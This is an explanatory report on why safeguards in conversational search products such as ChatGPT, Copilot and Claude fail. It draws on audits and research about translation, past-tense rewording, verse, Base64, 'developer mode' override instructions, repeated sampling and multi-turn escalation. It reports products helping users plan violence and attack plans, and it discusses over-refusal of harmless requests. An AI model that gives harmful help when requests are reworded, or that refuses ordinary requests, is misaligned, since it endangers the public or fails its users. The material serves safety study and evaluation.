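# Why safeguards on conversational search products fail under translation, rewording and instruction override

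## How does a conversational search product decide what to refuse?

A conversational search product is a chat assistant that answers questions in prose, using a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequence) and web pages it retrieves after receiving each question. Examples include ChatGPT's search function, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each product has safeguards, also called guardrails, which are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. It will usually refuse an open request in English for something dangerous, but a person can sometimes get the answer by translating the request, rewording it, or adding instructions that compete with those written by the company that runs the product.

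Refusals in a conversational search product come from several components, not from a single one that reads each question and decides every case. These components handle different pieces of text at different moments, and a user gets a refusal when any one of them stops the process.

### One question, from typing to answer

Suppose someone types "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The question is sensible, but an honest answer has to mention toxic gas, so it comes close to what safeguards are meant to refuse.

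Microsoft (2026) says that Copilot first runs the question through several input classifiers, together with the conversation so far and the operator's instructions. A safety classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories and can block what it flags. These classifiers run before the search, so they can't check the web pages that will shape the answer, or the answer itself. They also can't check motive directly, and a worried parent could type the same sentence as a poisoner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that tries to narrow this last gap in ChatGPT by combining safety signals from across conversations.

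The system prompt contains the instructions of the operator, the company running the product. The product places it before the user's message and usually hides it from the user. It is text for the model to follow and checks nothing by itself, and it was written before the user asked the question.

Next the product decides whether the question needs a web search. If it does, the product may reword the question before sending it to the search engine. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest drugs targeting CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then send narrower queries after the first results arrive. The cleaning question might become something like "dangerous household chemical combinations", which sounds worse than the original because it drops the word "never". Rewording can also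 reduce a troubling question to a few bland keywords. A filter that checked only the search query would miss the difference in both cases.

The search engine returns pages, and the product joins them to the question. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) write this step as M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R, where Q is the question, S(Q) is the search results, ‖ means "joined end to end", M is the model and R is its response. The question, the operator's rules and third-party web pages therefore all reach the model as one run of text, and the model has to tell them apart. Operators can screen the pages beforehand. Google, for instance, applies SafeSearch, its filter for explicit material, to the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*. Such screening is far from complete. When Luo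 and colleagues queried seven products about known malicious websites, 47% of the responses were risky.

The model then writes its answer from the system prompt, the conversation, the question and the pages, which is more information than the input check had. Its training makes it likely to decline some requests, and it should recognise this one as a safety question and reply with a list of warnings.

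Finally, output classifiers check what the model has written. The phrasing of the question matters much less at this stage, because a cleverly worded question doesn't make a plainly dangerous answer look safer. But the classifier still has to interpret the answer in whatever language and style the model used, and a passage that looks innocent alone can be harmful as part of a longer exchange.

### Four kinds of safeguard

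Users see much the same polite refusal whichever safeguard produced it, but the safeguards work and fail in quite different ways.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The learned tendency is spread across the model's internal numbers, so nobody can read off a list of what it will refuse. A trained model can decline a request that no one anticipated, but it can also answer one that its trainers would certainly have wanted it to decline. OpenAI tests this layer separately by running its jailbreak evaluations on the model without the classifiers that surround it in production. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in one such evaluation, made up of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In the finished product, a classifier may catch some of what the model lets through.

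A safety classifier is also trained, but it has one narrow job, and its developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this with the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. The company rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data from those rules, and retrained the classifier. People can read and debate the rules, but the classifier's verdict on any particular sentence is still a learned judgement, with whatever gaps its training examples left. Some classifiers use the numerical activity inside the model as it runs, rather than the text. OpenAI added these "activation classifiers" to GPT-5.6.

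A block list is a much cruder method, in which the product stops when it finds a match for any of a fixed set of words or phrases. Copilot has something that behaves like one, since Microsoft warns that Copilot may not produce creative content when a prompt contains "certain terms". Matching takes little computation and is predictable, but it ignores meaning. An English list misses a Finnish synonym unless somebody adds it. Microsoft also points out that a system that treats the word "gay" as potentially harmful can end up suppressing legitimate writing about LGBTQ people.

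A system-prompt rule is an instruction in ordinary language. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for Claude with a section on handling refusals, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes a rule from the Fable 5.1 version against giving guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs. Willison adds that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished, and these seem to include the web-search instructions. An operator can rewrite such a rule without retraining the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the way the model handled harmful requests. But a rule works only as long as the model gives it priority over everything else in the same input, including a user's message that contradicts it.

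Stacking these safeguards helps, but they may not fail independently. If three safeguards did fail independently and each missed one harmful request in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that attackers can defeat detection systems too, and that these systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. For example, a translation that takes a request outside the model's refusal training may well take it outside the classifier's training.

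### Bing in 2023, Copilot in 2026

Conversational search products have had layered safeguards almost from the start. In February 2023, Microsoft launched the new Bing, a version of its search engine with a chat function running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, gives an early and fairly full account of the product's design.

Bing sent GPT-4 the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results, and the system prompt, which Microsoft then called the "metaprompt". Classifiers flagged potentially harmful text in search queries, chat prompts and answers. When text was flagged, Bing could withhold the answer, steer the user to another topic, or send them back to ordinary search. Microsoft also required users to sign in to use the full product, and it capped the number of exchanges in a session because very long chats had produced replies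 that were repetitive or in the wrong tone.

To measure how well these safeguards worked, Microsoft began with red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It then automated part of the testing. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a conversational agent played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Microsoft had refined the labelling guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely matched those of human reviewers.

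Copilot in November 2026 has the same basic structure, with a few differences. Microsoft now describes the input classifiers as a crucial first step. Copilot then decides whether to search and which language model should reply, choosing among models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers. Refusal training is specific to each model, so two similar questions could in principle go to models that have learned to refuse different things. Microsoft's sample line from the system prompt has also changed, from an instruction to reply in the user's preferred language in 2023 to a ban on content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm in 2026.

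Microsoft tells users that its measures may occasionally fail to block harmful prompts or answers. It also says that Copilot performed best in English at release, though newer models have improved its performance in other languages. Microsoft gives no failure rate for any layer in either account, so outsiders can learn how the checks fit together but not how often each one fails.

### The terms, with a harmless example

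The terms for these failures are easier to learn from a low-stakes example. A film club's chat assistant might have one rule from its operator: never reveal how a film ends. For this assistant, giving away an ending counts as the harm.

A **jailbreak** is a request altered so that a model gives help it would otherwise refuse. For example, if a member asks for the ending and the model refuses, but the member then learns it by asking which characters appear in the closing shot, the second request is a jailbreak.

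**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow instructions other than its operator's. According to NIST, the weakness arises from joining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. The injection is direct if the member types that the club has dropped its spoiler rule, and indirect if the assistant retrieves a review page containing a planted instruction to reveal endings. People often confuse injections with jailbreaks, and the two overlap. A jailbreak is defined by what the user obtains, and an injection by the method used. The closing-shot question is a jailbreak without an injection because it contains no new instruction. An injection that only made the assistant answer in rhyme wouldn't be a jailbreak.

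**Prompt leakage** occurs when a product reveals its system prompt to a user. For example, the film assistant might print its spoiler rule word for word. The new Bing's metaprompt leaked within days of launch. OWASP, a volunteer-run software security project, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Its 2026 list of risks includes an entry for "hidden context exposure", according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

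The **unsafe rate** is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. If eight of 100 attempts to learn an ending succeed, the rate is 8%. Researchers also call this the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, and developers often publish something close to its reverse, such as OpenAI's "safe completion rate". The rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. OpenAI built one benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the benchmark's error rates don't represent average traffic.

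How well refusals hold up also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful against *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, at least one of ten attempts would work about 40% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a model that rarely fails on a single request can still fail against a persistent attacker.

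A narrower measure for translation is the **bypass rate**, the share of requests handled safely in English that receive a harmful answer after translation. If the film assistant withholds 90 of 100 endings in English, then reveals 18 of those 90 when the same questions are translated, the bypass rate is 20%. The ten endings it revealed in English don't count, since translation can't have caused those failures.

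**Over-refusal** means refusing a harmless request. For example, a product might refuse to say which cleaning products shouldn't be mixed, or a film assistant might refuse to give a film's running time. Evaluators need to measure over-refusal alongside the unsafe rate, because an assistant that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless. OpenAI therefore plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

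**High-resource languages** have a lot of text available for training, and **low-resource languages** have little. English and Spanish are high-resource, while Zulu and Scottish Gaelic are usually classed as low-resource. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since most studies class Hausa as low-resource even though tens of millions of people speak it. Researchers draw the line in different places, so two papers on "low-resource languages" may have tested quite different languages.

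### Three ways to change a request

The film assistant also helps to separate three changes that a user can make to a request.

*Translation* keeps the meaning and replaces nearly every word. "How does the film end?" becomes "Miten elokuva päättyy?" in Finnish. An English block list won't catch the Finnish question, and the classifiers and refusal training will work only to the extent that what they learned carries over to Finnish.

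*Rewording* keeps the same language but changes the expression, for example by using a synonym, a roundabout description or a different tense. It is hard to study because a new wording can shift the meaning. If the member asks about the film's final mood and the assistant says "sad", someone has to decide whether that answer gives away the ending.

With *competing instructions*, the user can leave the question unchanged and add text about how the model should treat it. For example, the user might assign the model a role whose usual behavior conflicts with the operator's rule.

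NIST classes translation and synonym-swapping as mismatched generalisation, where a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. It classes role-play and similar added instructions as competing objectives, where the goal of doing what the user asks conflicts with the model's safety goals. A single request can fall into both categories, because a user can translate a reworded question and add new instructions to it. To find out which change caused a safeguard to fail, researchers have to test the changes one at a time.

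## What have tests of deployed products found?

Researchers outside a company can test its product only by typing requests and recording the replies. These tests, called audits, show whether the safeguards as a whole worked, but seldom which one stopped a request or let it through. Audits have found two kinds of failure. Sometimes a product answers a harmful request straight away, and sometimes it refuses but the tester gets round the refusal.

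If a product answers a request straight away, its safeguards don't cover that request, whereas if it refuses at first and answers later, they detected the request at least once. Companies would have to fix these problems differently, and a good test result on one is only weak evidence about the other.

### Products that answered without any trick

In *Killer Apps* (March 2026), the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN tested whether chatbots would refuse to help users plan violence. The researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.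 The simulated teenager showed clear signs of mental distress, asked about past acts of violence, and then asked about targets and weapons. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, reports more than 700 responses, although she counts nine chatbots and nine scenarios.

*Killer Apps* measures baseline refusal, meaning how often a product declines when the user makes no attempt at evasion. The researchers even added clues to the user's intent, such as racist remarks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

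Eight of the ten products helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news, gives their refusal rates as 68% and 54%. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, so some of those responses must have discouraged the user without refusing.

Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* calls the findings limited in "scope and statistical rigor". If the researchers spread the responses evenly, each product gave only about 70. With so few, chance could move My AI's 54% by about 12 points either way, so its true refusal rate may be half or less. The results for Perplexity and Meta AI are too extreme for chance to explain.

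Deciding what should count as help is harder. Security Management's examples include ChatGPT giving out maps of a high school campus and Copilot giving detailed advice on rifles, but a new pupil or a hunter might ask for the same information. These answers were harmful because of what the user had said earlier, so CCDH was largely testing whether a product connects a question with the rest of the conversation. Researchers would also need to ask the same questions in harmless conversations to tell whether a product that refuses is making this connection or just refusing too often.

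### Refusals that testers got past

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It describes the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, publicly released on 18 November 2026. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It then randomly assigned two products to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

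GAO triggered safeguards in all four tests, including denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts. It got past them every time with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", and each product generated a plan in under 12 hours. The agency then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were feasible.

These tests are good evidence that a determined person can get round the safeguards of widely used products. GAO ran only one test per product, so the results don't provide an unsafe rate. They also can't be used to rank the products, because all four failed and GAO labels them Platform A to Platform D. GAO's summary doesn't identify the techniques, so a reader can't tell whether translation, rewording or competing instructions got past the safeguards.

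GAO also says the information wasn't new. It is concerned about how quickly the products combined existing information into viable plans, which took hours rather than weeks or months. According to Bot Mutiny, company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

Unlike a refusal, account suspension acts on the person rather than the text, so it works only if the company can keep that person out. OpenAI had banned the person who carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but the attacker opened a second account, according to Security Management.

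Estimating how often evasion works requires many attempts under fixed rules. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reports 420 such attempts. The researchers, all at McGill University, tested the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. They also tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. An API usually has fewer safeguards around the model than an app does, so comparing the two should show how much protection the app adds.

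A language model acted as the attacker, starting each conversation harmlessly and escalating turn by turn towards one of ten harmful goals, in categories such as inciting violence and bullying children. A second model noted any refusal and gave each reply two scores from 1 to 5, one for how convincing it was and one for how specific. An attack succeeded if the product gave a reply that scored at least 4 on both without refusing. Each product faced 60 attacks, three per goal in English and three per goal in French.

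Of the 420 attacks, 145 (35%) succeeded, but success rates differed greatly between systems. The figure for Claude's app in this table comes from subtracting the other systems' successes from the total.

| Product | Unsafe rate through the API | Unsafe rate in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

Meta AI's low rate came from a classifier that blocked requests before the model answered. Claude's rate was even lower through the API, which has fewer safeguards around the model, so its protection probably comes mostly from refusal training. Gemini's app was no safer than its API.

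These rates count both kinds of failure as successful attacks, so a high rate could mean that the product refused at first and then complied, or that it never refused.

A low unsafe rate against one automated method is weak reassurance about a patient human attacker. The McGill attacker almost always failed against Claude, but it followed a single method, and the Claude model behind the 2% figure was Haiku, a small one. GAO's testers, who got a feasible plan out of Claude that same spring, could spend hours on one goal and change technique whenever they met a refusal.

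### What changes with the language

Most audits that compare languages in live products have dealt with elections and misinformation, not weapons. The clearest figures on refusal come from *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, which studied a safeguard in Copilot and Gemini in the summer of 2024. Microsoft and Google had made the two chatbots refuse questions about elections, including ordinary ones that a voter might ask, after the nonprofit AI Forensics and the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur showed that chatbots would suggest spreading disinformation as a campaign strategy.

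Romano and colleagues wrote 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the US election. They used Google Translate to translate the questions into ten languages in all, and native speakers checked the translations. In July 2024, they asked Copilot each question twice from IP addresses in the Netherlands. The table gives the share of questions that Copilot refused.

| Language | EU election | US election |
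|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | about 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Swedish | 20–30% | about 50% |
| Greek | 20–30% | about 20% |
| Dutch | 20–30% | not stated |

A shortage of training text can't explain this pattern. German text is abundant, yet Copilot refused far fewer questions in German than in Polish. In Romanian, its refusal rate was more than twice as high for questions about the American election as for questions about the EU election.

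The wording tests suggest a better explanation, which is that a filter reacts to particular terms and covers some languages better than others. In tests across five languages that changed only the name of the election, Copilot refused 81% of questions that used "European parliamentary" or its translation and 62% of those that used "Euro". The web page's code also showed a fixed message in place of the model's answer, which suggests that the refusals came from a separate layer rather than from refusal training.

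Gemini refused 98 of 100 questions across five languages, so uneven coverage wasn't inevitable. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* had found the same contrast in May 2024, when Gemini refused every election question in every language tested, while Copilot did so only in some languages. But Google had put the safeguard in the product, not the model. When Romano and colleagues sent ten of the earlier campaign prompts to Gemini models through the API, the election refusals disappeared.

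This evidence concerns harmless questions, so it shows uneven coverage but doesn't measure how often the products give harmful answers. The McGill audit is more relevant because it used harmful goals in English and French, although the published comparison covers API access. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded in 67% of English runs and 57% of French ones. For Gemini the rates were 77% and 47%, and for Claude 0% and 3%. Each rate is based on 30 attacks, so ChatGPT's gap is only three attacks and could easily be chance. Gemini's gap of nine attacks is harder to dismiss, but the attacks succeeded more often in English than in French.

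Chatbots failed more often in English than in Italian or French in an audit by NewsGuard (2025), which tests how readily they repeat false news claims. Across ten chatbots, the failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French, according to the Social Science Research Council. NewsGuard attributes the Russian and Chinese results to the chatbots' use of state-controlled and lower-quality sources. If that is right, better refusals alone wouldn't fix the problem.

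A change of language can also affect some kinds of answer more than others. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models in English and Spanish on questions about voting in ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% in Spanish. Most of that drop came from missing details, such as a deadline. But when a question contained a false or misleading claim about elections, the models refuted it 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. Most were well-known claims that journalists had already checked, so the gap may not be as small for newer or more local rumours.

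ADL's *Lost in Translation* compares English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked about the war and about antisemitic claims. It found that every product named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian. For instance, when asked about a Persian adjective meaning "Jewlike", Gemini called the word antisemitic in its English answers but tended to discuss geopolitics in its Persian ones.

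ADL released the study in July 2026 without failure rates for either language. Its researchers used a language model to pick out themes and then read the answers themselves, working from machine translations of the Persian. A native speaker checked 20 of the translations. The stated design of eight questions, ten repeats, four products and two languages gives 640 responses, but ADL reports 800. The consistent direction across all four products is worth taking seriously, but ADL didn't publish enough to calculate the size of the gap. The study measures how products describe prejudice, and a product can do badly on that while still refusing dangerous requests.

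ADL and de la Fuente and colleagues both found that answers cited sources less often outside English. ADL collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. In the US election study, one in six Spanish answers to the misleading questions had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English. De la Fuente and colleagues think a model that cites nothing has probably skipped the web search. If so, the language of a question can change what a conversational search product does before any safeguard checks the answer. Some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun.

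None of these audits covered a low-resource language such as Zulu or Scottish Gaelic. Evidence on such languages comes mainly from benchmarks run on models, not from tests of products as the public uses them.

### Why results for one product disagree

Meta AI helped would-be attackers in 97% of its responses in CCDH's tests in late 2025. About six months later, it had the lowest unsafe rate of any app in the McGill audit, at 5%. The two teams tested different harms and scored the replies differently, and one posed as a teenager while the other used an automated attacker. The product may also have changed. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Meta and Microsoft both said they had made changes since CCDH's tests. An outsider can't work out how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

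Audits can cause such changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the group's research with substantially improving Copilot's German safeguards against election misinformation in 2024. The 28% refusal rate for German dates from July 2024, so it would be a poor guide to Copilot now.

Newer models do not always behave more safely. CCDH also tested ChatGPT on prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to its slides, hosted by Better Internet for Kids (2026), 53% of responses from GPT-5 contained harmful content, compared with 43% from the older GPT-4.

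Testers of an app may not know which model they are testing. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but found that the ChatGPT app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. They therefore can't say whether the app's lower unsafe rate came from its extra safeguards or from the different models. An API lets researchers choose the model, but it may leave out the system prompt and filters the app uses. De la Fuente and colleagues accepted that trade-off and tested five of their six models through APIs.

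Even an unchanged product can answer the same question differently on another day. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, so they treat differences between models as indicative. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation*, which studied ChatGPT's search function in late 2024, found that the product refused election questions less consistently than Copilot and Gemini did. A single refusal from such a product is little evidence that it will refuse the next person who asks.

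## Why can rewording turn a refusal into an answer?

Audits seldom show why a product refuses a request but answers a reworded version, because testers change their phrasing, story and technique as they go. Researchers who work directly on models can change one thing at a time. Their experiments, together with a theory from 2023, explain part of what happens.

### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested about 30 ways of altering a request on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They proposed that safety training fails for two reasons, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

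**Competing objectives** arise because developers train a chat model to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a user can write a request that makes them conflict. Suppose a member of the film club tells the assistant to open its reply in the voice of an excited trailer, then asks for the ending. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and training rewards the model for following it. A refusal would then be an unlikely continuation, because ordinary text rarely follows such an eager opening with a refusal.

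Wei and colleagues tested this account by adding different instructions to 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered one request without added instructions, seven when told to begin with words that implied agreement, and two when told to begin with a plain greeting. It answered eight when given rules against the usual phrases of a refusal, and none when the researchers reversed those rules. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, since extra text alone had little effect.

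They trace the conflict to the training target itself. In simplified form, the target that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, was to maximise

R − βD + γL

where R is a score for behaviour that people prefer, D is how far the model has drifted from its earlier version, L is how well it still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ are weights. A refusal in a place where ordinary text would carry on can raise R but do worse on the other two terms. A larger model trained on the same target would face the same trade-off, which is why Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove it.

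**Mismatched generalisation** arises because developers train a model's general abilities on far more, and more varied, text than they use for safety training. Developers might have trained the film assistant to withhold endings using examples written as normal sentences. If a member spells the question backwards, the model may be able to read it but have had no training to refuse questions in that form. Translating the question can have the same effect.

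To test the idea, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked for replies in the same code. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. Their ability to read the code had created a new way round the safeguards. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear because it couldn't read the code well enough to answer.

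Combining both kinds of change worked best, succeeding for 94% of requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) develops this point with the hypothesis that changes a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination makes the request less like anything in the safety training.

Later evidence suggests that the crudest ways of exploiting competing objectives have become much less effective. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested a familiar instruction to enter a rule-free "developer mode" on 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work comes from Beihang University and the security company 360, so it is partly vendor research. The instruction succeeded on an average of 10% of 100 harmful requests, mostly because it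 succeeded on 72% with one model, GLM-4.5. Five models gave harmful answers to 1% or fewer. When Xu and colleagues used a second copy of each model to screen the requests, fewer than 1% got through, because an order to ignore the rules is easy to spot.

The theory remains unproven. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data or inner workings, so they could test it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not sufficiently understood. Some results from experiments on ordinary rewording add to the doubt because they fit neither cause neatly.

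### The same request in other words

One of these experiments changed little more than verb tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2025, first posted in 2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. In the film club example, "How does the film end?" becomes "How did the film end for its first audiences?"

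Rewording a request once raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate from 1% to 57%. Allowing up to 20 attempts, each freshly reworded, raised it to 88%. With the same limit, the rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on the small Llama 3 8B. Those models are now old, but Xu and colleagues applied the same change to their 11 models and found an average unsafe rate of 57%, with GPT-5 at 45%. Their automated judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse as unsafe, so some of those answers may have had little practical value.

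*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* attributes the failure mainly to mismatched generalisation, on the grounds that the refusal examples used in training don't include past-tense requests. A further experiment supports this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were past-tense requests paired with refusals, and its rate of unsafe answers to requests it hadn't seen fell from 74% to zero. But it also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%, so it may have learned to avoid certain subjects as much as to recognise harm.

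This explanation fits OpenAI's o1 models less well. They write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but o1-preview still had an unsafe rate of 78% after 20 past-tense attempts. When an attempt succeeded, the summary of the reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model then treated it as a historical question and answered it. In those cases, the model recognized the possible harm but gave it too little weight. Treating the request as historical is partly reasonable. People who ask how something happened are often students or historians, so a change of tense can make a request look more innocent as well as less familiar.

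Verse is an unnatural way to ask for anything, but it can make models more likely to answer harmful requests. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a language model turn 1,200 harmful test prompts into poems. They sent each prompt once in prose and once in verse to 25 models from nine providers. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample. The overall share of replies judged unsafe rose from 8% for prose to 43% for verse, though the averages varied widely between providers.

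| Provider | Unsafe rate in prose | Unsafe rate in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for this pattern, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to prompts in verse than to prompts in prose. The gap between providers suggests that safety training can cover poems. It is unclear whether such training also makes models refuse harmless poems, because all 1,200 prompts were harmful and a model that refused every poem would have scored very well.

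Within the GPT-5 family, the rate of unsafe answers to prompts in verse rose with model size, from 1.5% for nano to 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full version. This resembles the Base64 result. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to find the request inside the metaphor, or may refuse by default when an input is strange, but they haven't tested either idea.

Emotional tone seems to matter less than the largest reported increase suggests. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles, such as fearful, flattering and threatening, and tried them on 16 models. They report that the rate of unsafe responses rose by up to 57 percentage points. On HarmBench, one of their three sets of requests, the average unsafe rate across the models was about 10% with the original wording and 36% with natural-sounding rewrites. Yet no single style averaged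 more than 14%, and the scolding and threatening versions stayed below 3%. These figures fit together best if a request counted towards the 36% when any of its 11 versions worked. If so, fearful, curious and kind wording worked slightly more often than plain wording, hostile wording worked less often, and most of the increase came from having 11 chances.

### Asking again

Repeating a request can turn a refusal into an answer even when the wording stays the same. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded when sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, half produced at least one reply that an AI judge with detailed scoring instructions rated as harmful.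 A cruder check, which looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, gave 100% because it also counted incoherent replies. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%.

To isolate the effect of rewording, researchers have to try the original request as many times as the reworded versions. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A study that compared one direct request with 20 rewordings could therefore find a rise from 2% to 33% even if the rewording had no effect. For GPT-4o, the fairer comparison is between the 1% success rate for direct requests and the 57% rate for one past-tense rewording. The rise from 57% to 88% comes from trying again with new versions.

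The GPT-4o figures also show that repeated attempts at the same request are far from independent. If every attempt had a 57% chance of succeeding, about one request in 20 million would fail on all 20 attempts. In the experiment, 12 in 100 did. Some requests must be much harder than others, so a string of failures suggests that the next attempt will probably fail too.

An average success rate doesn't show how much the chance of success differs between requests. A 2% average could mean that half the requests have a 4% chance on each attempt and the other half have none, in which case trying every request 20 times would succeed at least once on about 28% of all requests. It could also mean that one request in 50 always works and the rest never do, in which case the rate stays at 2% however many times anyone tries.

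*Escaping Alignment* (2026) models this by giving each combination of request and rewording its own probability, p, of producing an unsafe reply. If a user collects M replies to one version, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − p)ᴹ. When p is close to zero, repeating the same words is unlikely to work, but a rewording has its own p, which may be higher. The model therefore has separate counts for rewordings and repeated replies. It also allows for the judge's mistakes, which accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 100, a batch of 20 safe replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

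The assumption that attempts are independent also fails because people learn from refusals. They can guess which part of a request caused the refusal and change that part, so the chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next. It can also drop to zero if the company closes the account.

### Conversations over several turns

A long conversation lets a user reword, retry and learn from each reply. It also lets the user spread a request over many messages, none of which looks harmful alone. The film club member might ask who is in the cast, then who was on set for the final day of shooting, then why one character's costume changed to black. Each answer becomes part of the text the model works from, and together the answers reveal the ending, even though the member never asked for it.

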